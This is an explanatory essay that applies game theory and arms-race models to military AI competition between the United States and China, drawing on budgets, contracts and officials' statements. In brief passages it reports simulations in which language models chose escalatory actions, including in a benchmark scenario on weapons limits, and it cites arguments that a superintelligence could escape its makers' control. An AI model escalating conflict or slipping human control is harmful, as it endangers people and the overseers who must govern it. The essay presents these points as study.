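# Cooperation among states under anarchy and the military AI arms race

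## Anarchy, cooperation and military AI: the basic ideas

In international relations theory, the study of cooperation under anarchy concerns how states restrain themselves and keep agreements with each other when nobody can force them to. Anarchy here means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce their agreements, not disorder. States under anarchy have both run arms races and negotiated arms control. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) asked why cooperation emerges in some cases and not in others, even though anarchy is constant. The same question now applies to military AI, because no court or world government could hold two rivals to a promise to go slower with it. Military AI means AI that armed forces use or develop for fighting, targeting, intelligence, cyber operations, planning or command.

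Inside a country, a firm can sue a partner who breaks a contract, and the partner knows this when signing, but a state has no such recourse against another state. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) adds that leaders and their aims change, so even a government that sincerely wants to keep a bargain cannot bind its successors. The other side therefore has to consider how future governments might act.

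### Cooperation, harmony and Deadlock

Cooperation, as theorists use the word, means that states adjust their policies to each other to reach a result each prefers to having no adjustment. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, distinguished this from harmony, in which the policy each state picks for its own reasons already serves the others' goals. Under harmony no state has an incentive to defect, that is, to break or refuse mutual restraint, so none needs an agreement. Keohane thought harmony was rare in world politics and regarded cooperation as a reaction to conflict or the prospect of it.

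Suppose two nuclear powers each promise to keep a human in charge of any decision to launch nuclear weapons. If both would have done so anyway because they feared their own machines would make mistakes, their promise is an example of harmony. It is cooperation only if they would otherwise have let software make part of the decision.

In Deadlock, at the other extreme, at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so no agreement can benefit both. Oye gave the example of a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer racing to arms control. Better drafting or more trust would not produce an agreement, since both prefer the race. Observers can easily mistake Deadlock for failed diplomacy, and harmony for successful diplomacy. Oye repeated the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that analysts who see conflict should consider Deadlock before any subtler explanation,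 and those who see cooperation should consider harmony.

States that want only safety can still end up arming against each other, because the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Theorists call this the security dilemma. Jervis gave the example of the British navy, which had to be large enough to protect Britain's shipping lanes and so inevitably threatened any country with a coast, colonies or sea trade.

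### The choice between restraint and arming

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game, in the mathematical sense, that captures how two sides can both lose by each acting sensibly. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately, each of whom does better by informing on the other. For states, the choice is between restraint (not fielding some military AI system) and arming (fielding it). Each must choose without knowing what the other will do. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gave the possible results these values:

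| | State B holds back | State B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **State A arms** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The temptation payoff, T, is what a state gets when it alone defects (5). The reward, R, is what each state gets when both cooperate (3). The punishment, P, is what each gets when both defect (1). S, which Axelrod called the sucker's payoff, is what a state gets when it alone cooperates (0). Any situation with T above R, R above P and P above S has the basic structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Axelrod also required R to exceed the average of T and S, which it does here, since 3 is more than 2.5. Without that condition, the two states could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by both cooperating.

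If state B holds back, state A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by arming. A should therefore arm whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion, so both arm and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Exchanging promises beforehand changes none of this, because the payoffs stay the same. If an authority fined any state 3 points for arming, however, arming against a restrained rival would yield 2 instead of 5, and arming against an armed rival would yield −2 instead of 1. Holding back would then be the better choice in both cases, as it would be with any fine above 2. Under anarchy, nobody can impose such a fine, so states have to find a substitute for it.

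States may arm out of greed for T, the chance to get ahead while the other side holds back, or out of fear of S, being the only one to hold back. These motives call for different remedies. Jervis thought the second, the fear of exploitation, drives the security dilemma most strongly. The Pentagon's top AI officer expressed this fear in response to calls for a slowdown in AI development in 2026, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). The remark doesn't show whether the United States would prefer joint restraint to a joint build-up, so it fits a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Deadlock equally well.

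The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured a state's payoffs on such a scale. In a single round only their order matters, so both sides would still arm if T were 50. Their sizes also matter when the same states expect to face the choice again. In a later short version of the book, Axelrod listed arms races among the problems that can take the form of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether a particular race does so depends on facts about the states in it.

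### How the theory arose

Political scientists combined these ideas over about seven years. Jervis began in 1978 with the observation that anarchy affects some states more than others, and he traced the difference to what each stands to gain or lose by trusting others. Axelrod used computer tournaments to study what happens when the same players meet repeatedly. In 1985, the journal *World Politics* published a symposium that applied one framework to both security and economics. Its cases included the origins of the First World War, arms races, trade wars and the monetary conflicts of the 1930s.

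In the introduction, Oye named three conditions on which cooperation depends. The first is the payoffs, which determine whether there is anything to agree on and how strongly each side is tempted to cheat. The second is the shadow of the future, which is how much states weigh expected later dealings when making a choice now. A state that will need its rival's restraint next year has a reason not to exploit that rival today. The third is the number of players, because cooperation becomes harder as more states have to take part.

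Oye wanted the framework to explain why states cooperated in one case and failed to in another, and to help governments bring cooperation about, since they can alter all three conditions to some degree. For example, a government that buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones reduces what it could gain from a surprise attack and gives its rival less to fear. Oye acknowledged, however, that a state that limits its own power to exploit others often makes itself easier to exploit.

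In the closing essay, *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) were more cautious about the three conditions. They held that the conditions explain cooperation and discord "to a considerable extent", but also found that leaders' perceptions often decide the outcome, and that how well reciprocity works depends on how states link issues and on the institutions in which they negotiate.

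Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of International Regimes*, objected that the new work treated each state as a single rational actor and neglected the domestic politics that shape foreign policy. Oye had conceded part of this, noting that arms makers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even in response to a rival's restraint. The objection probably applies more strongly to AI than it did to missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out, following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while private companies are driving AI. A model that treats the United States as a single player leaves out the firms that build the systems. It can still show what a government would want from an agreement, but it is less useful for judging whether the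 government could carry out its side.

### What armed forces use AI for

Fujimoto and Benz define military AI systems as those that national armed forces develop, operate or use. This definition covers a great deal of software with little else in common.

Decision support and targeting is the military use of AI with the most visible record in war. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the US company Palantir, combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran. A senior Pentagon official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. That figure covers the whole campaign, so it cannot show how much of the pace came from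 the software. The military is already looking beyond Maven to AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported on one such tool in June.

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a further human order. The nearest current example is the "drone wingman", an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with piloted fighters. Defense One reported in June 2026 that the US Air Force had given Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build its first ones. Whether such an aircraft is an autonomous weapon depends on what its software and orders allow it to do alone, and an observer cannot tell either from the outside of the aircraft.

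Armed forces are secretive about cyber operations, so there is little evidence on AI's part in them. Fujimoto and Benz instead describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played the military or foreign-policy leaders of simulated nations. The models could choose actions ranging from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five showed some escalation early on, but they chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar results in twelve newer models. These experiments are much more relevant to whether a model would choose to attack than to how well armed forces can use AI to break into a network.

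Nuclear command is the system through which leaders receive warnings and give orders about nuclear weapons. The US plan called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, set out in 2022, would link sensors, commanders and forces across all the services and use AI to sort incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. Fujimoto and Benz note that one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications into it. This is far from letting a machine decide on a launch, but it could put AI between the raw warning data and the person who decides.

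General-purpose models are the same chatbots and assistants that civilians use, adapted for military work. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to its GenAI.mil platform for work with sensitive but unclassified information. The platform also offers Grok and Google's Gemini, and is open to 3 million military and civilian staff, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Within weeks, it had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham.

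A single limit on "military AI" would have to cover all of this, and the payoffs are unlikely to be the same throughout. A state would find it hard to give up a targeting system that has just proved useful in a war, whatever its rival offered. Errors in nuclear command threaten both sides, which may make joint restraint more valuable there and cheating less so. Some uses are also harder to detect than others. Satellites can photograph aircraft on a runway, but a chatbot can switch from drafting supply orders to helping plan an attack with no outward change. All of these examples except the laboratory experiments are American, and a negotiator would need to know as much about the other side's programmes.

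An official trying to arrange restraint on one of these uses, or an outsider judging whether a proposed restraint could hold, first needs evidence that the states are in fact racing each other and some idea of whether the payoffs look like a Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock. If both sides would gain from restraint, it still has to survive repeated rounds without an enforcer, including when one side cares more about its lead over the other than about its own gain. Negotiators then have to decide which uses to limit, which states to include, how to prove compliance without exposing secrets, and how quickly inspectors would have to find a breach. Meanwhile, the same governments will be quarrelling over trade and chips, which could help or wreck a deal, and one of them has to make the first move.

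## Establishing whether states are racing each other

An official who hopes to slow military AI first has to find out whether rival states are arming because of each other. Two states can both build quickly without reacting to each other, just as two neighbours might both buy solar panels because the price fell. In that case, one state's promise to hold back gives the other no reason to stop.

### What counts as an arms race

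*The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) treats arms races as lasting rivalries in which two hostile powers compete to acquire military capability. The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a stricter definition in 1979, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) later applied to AI. Wallace's definition requires two or more nations to raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of military competition between them and not unrelated domestic forces. Their foreign and defence policies must also depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable.

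Wallace considered growth in military spending of 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, normal. In an arms race, he held, growth exceeds 10% and may reach 20 or 25%. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, so a borderline case can count as a race under one definition but not another.

An analyst therefore has to check for hostility, unusually fast growth, and action and reaction. Hostility is usually easy to establish, and budgets show growth if governments report them honestly. Reaction is much harder to establish, because the analyst has to show why a government spends.

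### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described action and reaction with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is state A's level of arms, y is state B's, and dx/dt is the rate at which A's arms grow. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, and k is the strength of that reaction per unit of B's arms. The term −ax, which Richardson called "fatigue", means that the more arms A has, the more their cost holds back further growth. The constant g is "grievance", a push to arm that would exist even if B had no arms. The letters l, b and h are the corresponding constants for B.

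If fatigue outweighs reaction (ab > kl), both states settle at some level of arms. If reaction is stronger (kl > ab), each increase provokes a bigger one and arms grow without limit.

Suppose both states start with 10 units of arms, fatigue is 0.3 and grievance is 2. With a weak reaction of 0.1, each state adds 1 unit a year in response to its rival, loses 3 to fatigue and adds 2 from grievance, so both stay at 10. With a reaction of 0.4, each adds 4 units instead of 1 in response to its rival in the first year, and so rises to 13. In the second year each adds 5.2 − 3.9 + 2 = 3.3 units, and the increases keep growing.

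Richardson tested the model on the spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth in that spending as support. But, as Smith points out, purely internal processes can produce the same growth. A might ignore B completely while its existing programmes create demand for more through contractors, careers and bases. If this demand adds a tenth of A's arms each year, on top of the same constant push of 2, A's arms again go from 10 to 13 to 16.3. Both explanations fit the figures equally well until B does something different. In the table, B cuts its arms to 5 straight after the count in year 2 and keeps them there.

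| Year | B's arms | A's arms if A reacts to B | A's arms if domestic forces drive A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

Rival states seldom run this experiment, and statistical work on ordinary spending data has been disappointing. Smith finds limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's kind. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. States may still be responding to each other, because the results depend on how researchers measure spending and which other variables they include. Richardson also said the equations described only "what people would do if they did not stop to think", whereas governments look ahead, and one that expects its rival to arm may spend first.

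### Scharre's argument and the figures since

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. The United States and China arguably met Wallace's conditions of rivalry and comparable strength, but their spending on military AI did not meet his standard for an arms race. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre also objected that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons.

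Scharre thought "security dilemma" was a better label than "arms race", because states can fall into a security dilemma without spending much. For example, they might automate decisions to keep pace with an enemy, or field systems before testing them properly.

A weakness of the spending argument, however, is that 0.7% is a share of the budget, while Wallace's test concerns growth. A small item can grow very fast, and a defence budget can surge without much of it going to AI.

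Both the share and the growth look very different in the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The Pentagon asked for $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that connect commanders, sensors and forces, about 4% of a total request of $1,450 billion. It asked for another $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. These categories are broader than those in the 2020 estimate, so the shares are only roughly comparable. The total request was 44% above the previous year's budget, which far exceeds Wallace's thresholds even after adjusting for inflation.

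Congress has not agreed to pay for all this. About three-quarters of the money for AI and autonomous systems, $85.2 billion, depended on a separate $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. In November the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said a package of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its draft bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. The Pentagon had wanted about $75 billion, but the two figures may not cover the same programmes.

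The senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee expected the final total to be closer to $1 trillion, as Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons: Congress 'Out Of Time' To Do Reconciliation*. The request would raise American military spending by 44% from the 2026 total of $1,009 billion, but spending will hardly grow if that forecast is right. An analyst who used only the request would infer an arms race from spending that Congress may never approve.

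The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office that oversees uncrewed systems, received $225.9 million in 2026, and the administration requested about $54 billion for 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request "consolidates" all uncrewed efforts, so some of the increase probably reflects existing work listed under a new heading.

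The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) proposes $53.6 billion for drones, including $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. Only $4.5 billion would go to the software, controls and testing that let autonomous systems work together.

Deployment is growing too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in October that the Pentagon would deal with "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions later, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. The Army planned a slower buildup, with tens of thousands of small drones arriving in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. A drone that a soldier steers by remote control may contain very little AI, so these numbers are better evidence of mass production than of autonomy. US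 forces' use of the Maven targeting system in the Iran war is stronger evidence of AI in combat.

China publishes much less. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied public contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded between April and November 2020. It estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems, and treated this as a minimum. For a later study, CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Those notices show a wide programme, but comparing a count of contracts with a dollar estimate does not give a growth rate.

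In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo meeting that the PLA should make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). The American budget documents refer to "continued American dominance in AI-enabled warfare". These statements establish that both governments want military AI, but they don't establish that each wants it because of the other.

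On this evidence, Scharre's claim that military AI was too small to count as a race no longer describes what the Pentagon wants. But Wallace's full test is still not met. American growth depends on a budget that Congress has not passed, nobody outside China can calculate China's growth rate, and fast growth on both sides would not show what caused it.

### What published budgets cannot show

Some of the spending is secret. The American request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" and gives no unclassified details. China's public contracts presumably leave out its most sensitive work.

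Much of the relevant spending also happens outside defence budgets. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers on the race to build AI that matches people at most tasks. In it, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are deeply mixed and often do the same things. When the Pentagon puts a commercial model on its GenAI.mil platform, its budget includes the price of access but not the company's development costs. A state with strong AI companies could therefore gain a lot of military capability with little military spending.

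Even an accurate spending total would not show how much military capability a state gained from AI. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reported that CSET researchers had found many Chinese military AI projects with short timelines and described them as "fast-paced and relatively inexpensive experimentation". If such experiments work, China's forces could improve quickly while spending on AI stays modest.

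### Reasons for arming that have little to do with the rival

Many scholars reject the idea that states arm mainly in reaction to each other. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, who thought that research on the history of particular weapons had made this idea highly doubtful, and that internal needs mostly drove armaments policy. Several such needs could be driving military AI.

Armed services and legislators have favourite programmes. The Senate committee's bill would add $1.4 billion for eight C-130J transport aircraft for the Air National Guard, which is hard to explain as a response to Chinese AI. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, seems to have different priorities. He said the department would consider how many "exquisite weapons" to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones if the reconciliation money failed to arrive (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to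 buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

Companies want the contracts. Hegseth has promised to make it easier for new firms to compete with established suppliers, which will enlarge the group that gains from continued orders. China also has a mix of established and new suppliers. State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the PLA dominate the list of top AI contract winners, but newer firms without those ties won 764 contracts, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. Most of these newer firms were founded after 2010, and many also sell to civilian customers.

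Commercial investment in AI gives militaries a reason to adopt it apart from rivalry. Armed forces may adopt a chatbot for the same reason an insurance company would, which is that it has become good enough to save staff time. Two rival militaries would then take up AI in the same years without either responding to the other.

US officials have also come to describe the competition as a race. In 2018 a senior Pentagon official, Michael Griffin, called for more investment in AI while saying that the United States was not yet in an AI arms race. By 2020 the Air Force's chief buyer, Will Roper, was warning about a "digital arms race with China". The 2027 request introduces its plan for government-owned AI computing with the words "To win the AI arms race". Officials may talk this way because they believe it or because it helps them get money from Congress, but it can have real effects either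 way. Scharre warned that such claims could encourage other states to skimp on testing, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's technology, whether or not they are right. Talk of a race could therefore lead China to arm faster, even if it began as a budget argument in Washington.

Wars elsewhere also make it harder to tell whether states are racing each other. The Pentagon says its drone plan builds on "lessons learned from recent conflicts", and Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) linked the request to weapons used in the Iran war. The US is therefore responding to foreign threats, but not necessarily to China. Smith notes that two countries reacting to a third can produce the same growth as two countries reacting to each other.

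### Domestic politics and the two-level game

Like Haggard and Simmons, Helen Milner objected to the neglect of domestic politics. In *International Theories of Cooperation among Nations* (1992), she argued that domestic politics shapes what a state wants, which strategies it can follow and whether it carries out its agreements. The payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma are therefore the result of a domestic political contest. If drone makers gain influence in Washington, the American payoff from arming rises even though nothing has changed in China.

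In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam connected international and domestic politics by picturing a negotiator playing at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at the international table, and the legislators, officials and interest groups whose consent the negotiator needs sit at the domestic table. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win enough support at home the negotiator's "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

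Suppose the Pentagon would accept a limit on autonomous weapons only if it could keep its drone programme, while China's leaders would accept one only if the United States cut that programme. The two countries' win-sets, meaning the agreements each could get approved at home, would not overlap, and goodwill between the two presidents would not produce a deal. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject anything less. But if both sides' win-sets are small, they may not overlap at all.

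Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its word, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get its own side to go along. President Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty limiting nuclear missiles and bombers in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. An American treaty on military AI would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Chinese leaders face no such vote, but they would still need the PLA and its suppliers to comply, and outsiders can see much less of that process.

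Domestic politics can also favor restraint. If cheap drones take funding from crewed aircraft, the makers and pilots of those aircraft might welcome a limit on drones.

### Why the cause matters, and how to find it

In the numerical example, B's cut from 16.3 to 5 brought A's arms down when A was reacting to B. When domestic forces drove A's arming, the same cut left B with a quarter of A's arms within a year. A state gains very little by offering restraint to a rival driven by domestic forces. It also has reason to doubt any promise the rival makes in return, since the contractors, armed services and ministers who want the weapons will remain in place after an agreement is signed.

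Even when arming has domestic causes, an agreement might help by removing one argument for it. Legislators who have funded a programme because of China may question it more closely once China has visibly stopped. Such arming can also end for domestic reasons, as the fate of the reconciliation package suggests.

Most real cases will be mixtures, so the practical task is to judge how much of a state's arming depends on its rival. Several signs would help:

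| What to look at | If the rival drives arming | If domestic forces drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Spending changes after news of the rival's programmes, allowing for budget delays | Spending changes after elections, new appointments or new commercial products |
| Purchases | Forces buy answers to particular systems the rival has | Forces buy what favoured suppliers already make |
| A slowdown by the rival | Orders slow as well | Orders continue |
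| A shortage of money | Programmes aimed at the rival survive | Programmes with the most supporters survive |
| Internal planning papers | Officials cite the rival's capabilities in private too | Officials mention the rival mainly in speeches and budget requests |

The timing of military spending suggests that the United States does not react quickly to China. The Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy, estimated that China's spending on all military equipment overtook America's in 2022 and reached $158 billion in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon's, according to *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026). American spending slowed in those years while Chinese spending accelerated. The 2027 request could be a late reaction, but it also followed a war with Iran and a boom in commercial AI.

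Purchases are also ambiguous evidence of a race. The Pentagon's request for $20.6 billion for defences against uncrewed systems is plainly a response to other forces' drones, but not necessarily China's. Iran and Russia also have drones, and a Chinese promise of restraint would not remove that threat.

Congress may soon create something close to the experiment in the numerical example. If it refuses most of the drone and AI money for reasons unrelated to China, American spending will grow much less than Chinese planners had reason to expect in April. A slowdown in the PLA's AI contracts over the following two or three years would then suggest that China had been reacting to the United States. Continued growth would point to domestic causes, although Chinese planners might also be responding to American companies, whose AI spending does not depend on Congress.

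## Working out which game the rivals are playing

Whether two states that arm in response to each other have anything to agree on depends on how each ranks four outcomes: racing alone (T), both holding back (R), both racing (P) and holding back alone (S). The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of several possible rankings, and an official who misjudges the ranking will look for the wrong remedy.

### Four ways to rank the same results

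| Game | Ranking, best result first | What it implies for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T, R, P, S | In a single round, each side does better by racing whatever the other does |
| Stag Hunt | R, T, P, S | Each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | Each side wants to race alone, but would sooner give way than have both race |
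| Deadlock | P above R for at least one side, for example T, P, R, S | No agreement on restraint can benefit both |

The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau. Hunters surround a stag, and all will eat well if everybody stays in place. If one hunter runs after a rabbit, he eats lightly, while the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Nobody gains by deserting companions who stay, so the only reason to leave is the fear that somebody else will. Jervis pointed out that this fear can be enough to make a hunter who will starve without food that day take the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

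In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, but a collision is the worst result for both. Oye judged cooperation more likely in Chicken and the Stag Hunt than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He also warned that repeating Chicken may make cooperation less likely, since a driver may refuse to swerve today to frighten the other into swerving next time.

Oye compared Wagner's advice to suspect Deadlock first with the rule medical students learn about diagnosis, to think of horses before zebras when they hear hoofbeats. An official who sees two states building drone swarms can apply the advice by asking whether both governments would accept a fair limit that neither could cheat on. If either would refuse, the two are in Deadlock. If both would accept, they could gain from cooperating, and something other than Deadlock is preventing it.

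Governments seldom publish how they rank the possible outcomes, and their internal papers may not contain a full ranking. Jervis found a British army memo of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and recommended building. He never considered the outcome in which neither built.

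Outside analysts can also assume a game without evidence. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing language models, presents a limit on autonomous weapons as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which holding back alone is "by far my worst case". Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit. The scenario sets the payoffs, so neither answer is evidence of what Washington or Beijing prefers. If the scenario had made a build-up by both sides worse than holding back alone, the same weapons would have produced a game of Chicken.

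### When a race endangers both sides

A race can harm both sides through accidents, unintended war or systems that nobody can control. If both states lose an amount *a* when one of them races and *b* when both do, the standard payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 become T = 5 − *a*, R = 3, P = 1 − *b* and S = −*a*.

| Shared loss | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
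| *a* = 2.5, *b* = 3 | 2.5 | 3 | −2 | −2.5 | Stag Hunt |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 3 | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 | Chicken |
| *a* = 2.5, *b* = 4 | 2.5 | 3 | −3 | −2.5 | Harmony: restraint is best whatever the rival does |

A state facing a restrained rival does worse by racing than by holding back when *a* is above 2, because 5 − *a* is then less than 3. If the rival is already racing, the state does better by holding back only when *b* exceeds *a* by more than 1. This choice depends on how much danger the second racer adds, not on the total danger. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 10.5, any race is a disaster, but a state whose rival is racing still gets −9.5 by joining in and −10 by staying out.

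The incentive to deploy a system alone therefore depends on the kind of danger it poses. If one side's faulty warning software could start a nuclear war, then *a* is large and neither side gains much by being the only one to use such software. A drone swarm that sometimes hits the wrong truck does almost no harm to the rival's capital, so each side is still tempted to field one alone.

Knowing that the game is a Stag Hunt also doesn't establish how much trust is enough. With *a* = 2.5 and *b* = 3, a state that thinks its rival is 50% likely to hold back has an expected payoff of 0.25 whether it holds back or races. It should hold back if it thinks the probability is higher than 50%, and race if it thinks the probability is lower.

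### Offence, defence and the ability to tell them apart

Much of the gap between T and S comes from the weapons, and Jervis traced it to two variables. One is the offence–defence balance, meaning whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one and the race dies down, as it does in Richardson's equations when reaction is weak. If striking first gives a large advantage, even a peaceful state may attack in a crisis for fear that the other is about to.

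The other variable is whether the weapons that protect a state differ from those that threaten its neighbours. Jervis conceded that almost no weapon is useful only for attack, but he thought comparisons were possible. Weapons that cannot move, or cannot reach far into enemy territory, mostly help defenders. Those that break through fortifications or depend on surprise mostly help attackers. Together the two variables give four possible worlds:

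| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first | The security dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe with modest forces |
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed; an attacker's purchases give warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states need only defensive arms, and aggressors reveal themselves |

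Jervis tested the scheme on the two world wars. Before 1914, leaders thought attack had a big advantage, so they armed heavily and hurried to mobilise, but trenches and machine guns favoured defence. Between the wars, Britain and France expected defence to dominate and took a more relaxed military posture. This would have kept the peace if Germany had been content with its borders. The scheme explains when the security dilemma is severe, but it is little help against a state that wants conquest. It also depends on leaders' beliefs, which were wrong in 1914 and could be wrong about AI.

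In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) disputes the assumption that a stronger offence always makes things worse. In a formal model of two states under anarchy, a greater offensive advantage leads to better outcomes under certain conditions. So the dangerous column of the table is a reason for concern, but it does not determine what will happen.

Drone swarms can be used for attack or defence. If a drone costs less than whatever shoots it down, the attacker has a cost advantage. But a short-range swarm that destroys vehicles as they cross a border is mainly useful for holding ground, while one that can reach distant air bases without warning is mainly useful for a surprise attack. Observers can estimate range from an aircraft's size and shape, but they can't estimate autonomy that way, so by Jervis's tests range is the better guide to a swarm's purpose. It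 is still imperfect, because short-range weapons can cover an advance, as Egypt's air defences did in its 1973 attack on Israel.

Cyber tools come closer to the doubly dangerous world. A program that finds software flaws is equally useful for repairing one's own networks and for breaking into someone else's. Attacks also depend heavily on surprise, because a defender who learns of a flaw can fix it. A state that knows of a secret flaw therefore has a reason to exploit it early in a crisis. It is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and the answer may depend on whether attackers can find flaws faster than defenders can find and repair them.

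Whether decision-support software is offensive or defensive depends on the forces it serves. Jervis counted systems that warn of an attack as defensive, so software that spots approaching aircraft sooner is defensive too. Software that picks targets faster can help either the attacker or the defender. Jervis also argued that nuclear powers are safe when each can retaliate after any attack, which makes tools for hunting missile submarines offensive, even though they are used to destroy weapons and not cities. By the same reasoning, AI that located submarines or mobile missile launchers would alarm a rival more than AI that guided tanks.

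### Would a race to superintelligence be a Stag Hunt?

The boldest recent claims about payoffs concern superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters of a race assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that assumption and also assume that states are well informed and put survival first. They argue that these premises make racing a mistake.

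If superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to military conflict. A system strong enough to defeat other militaries would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states prefer mutual restraint to every other result and that each would race only out of fear that the other is racing. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt. They also think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because both states would do so much better under joint restraint than in a joint race.

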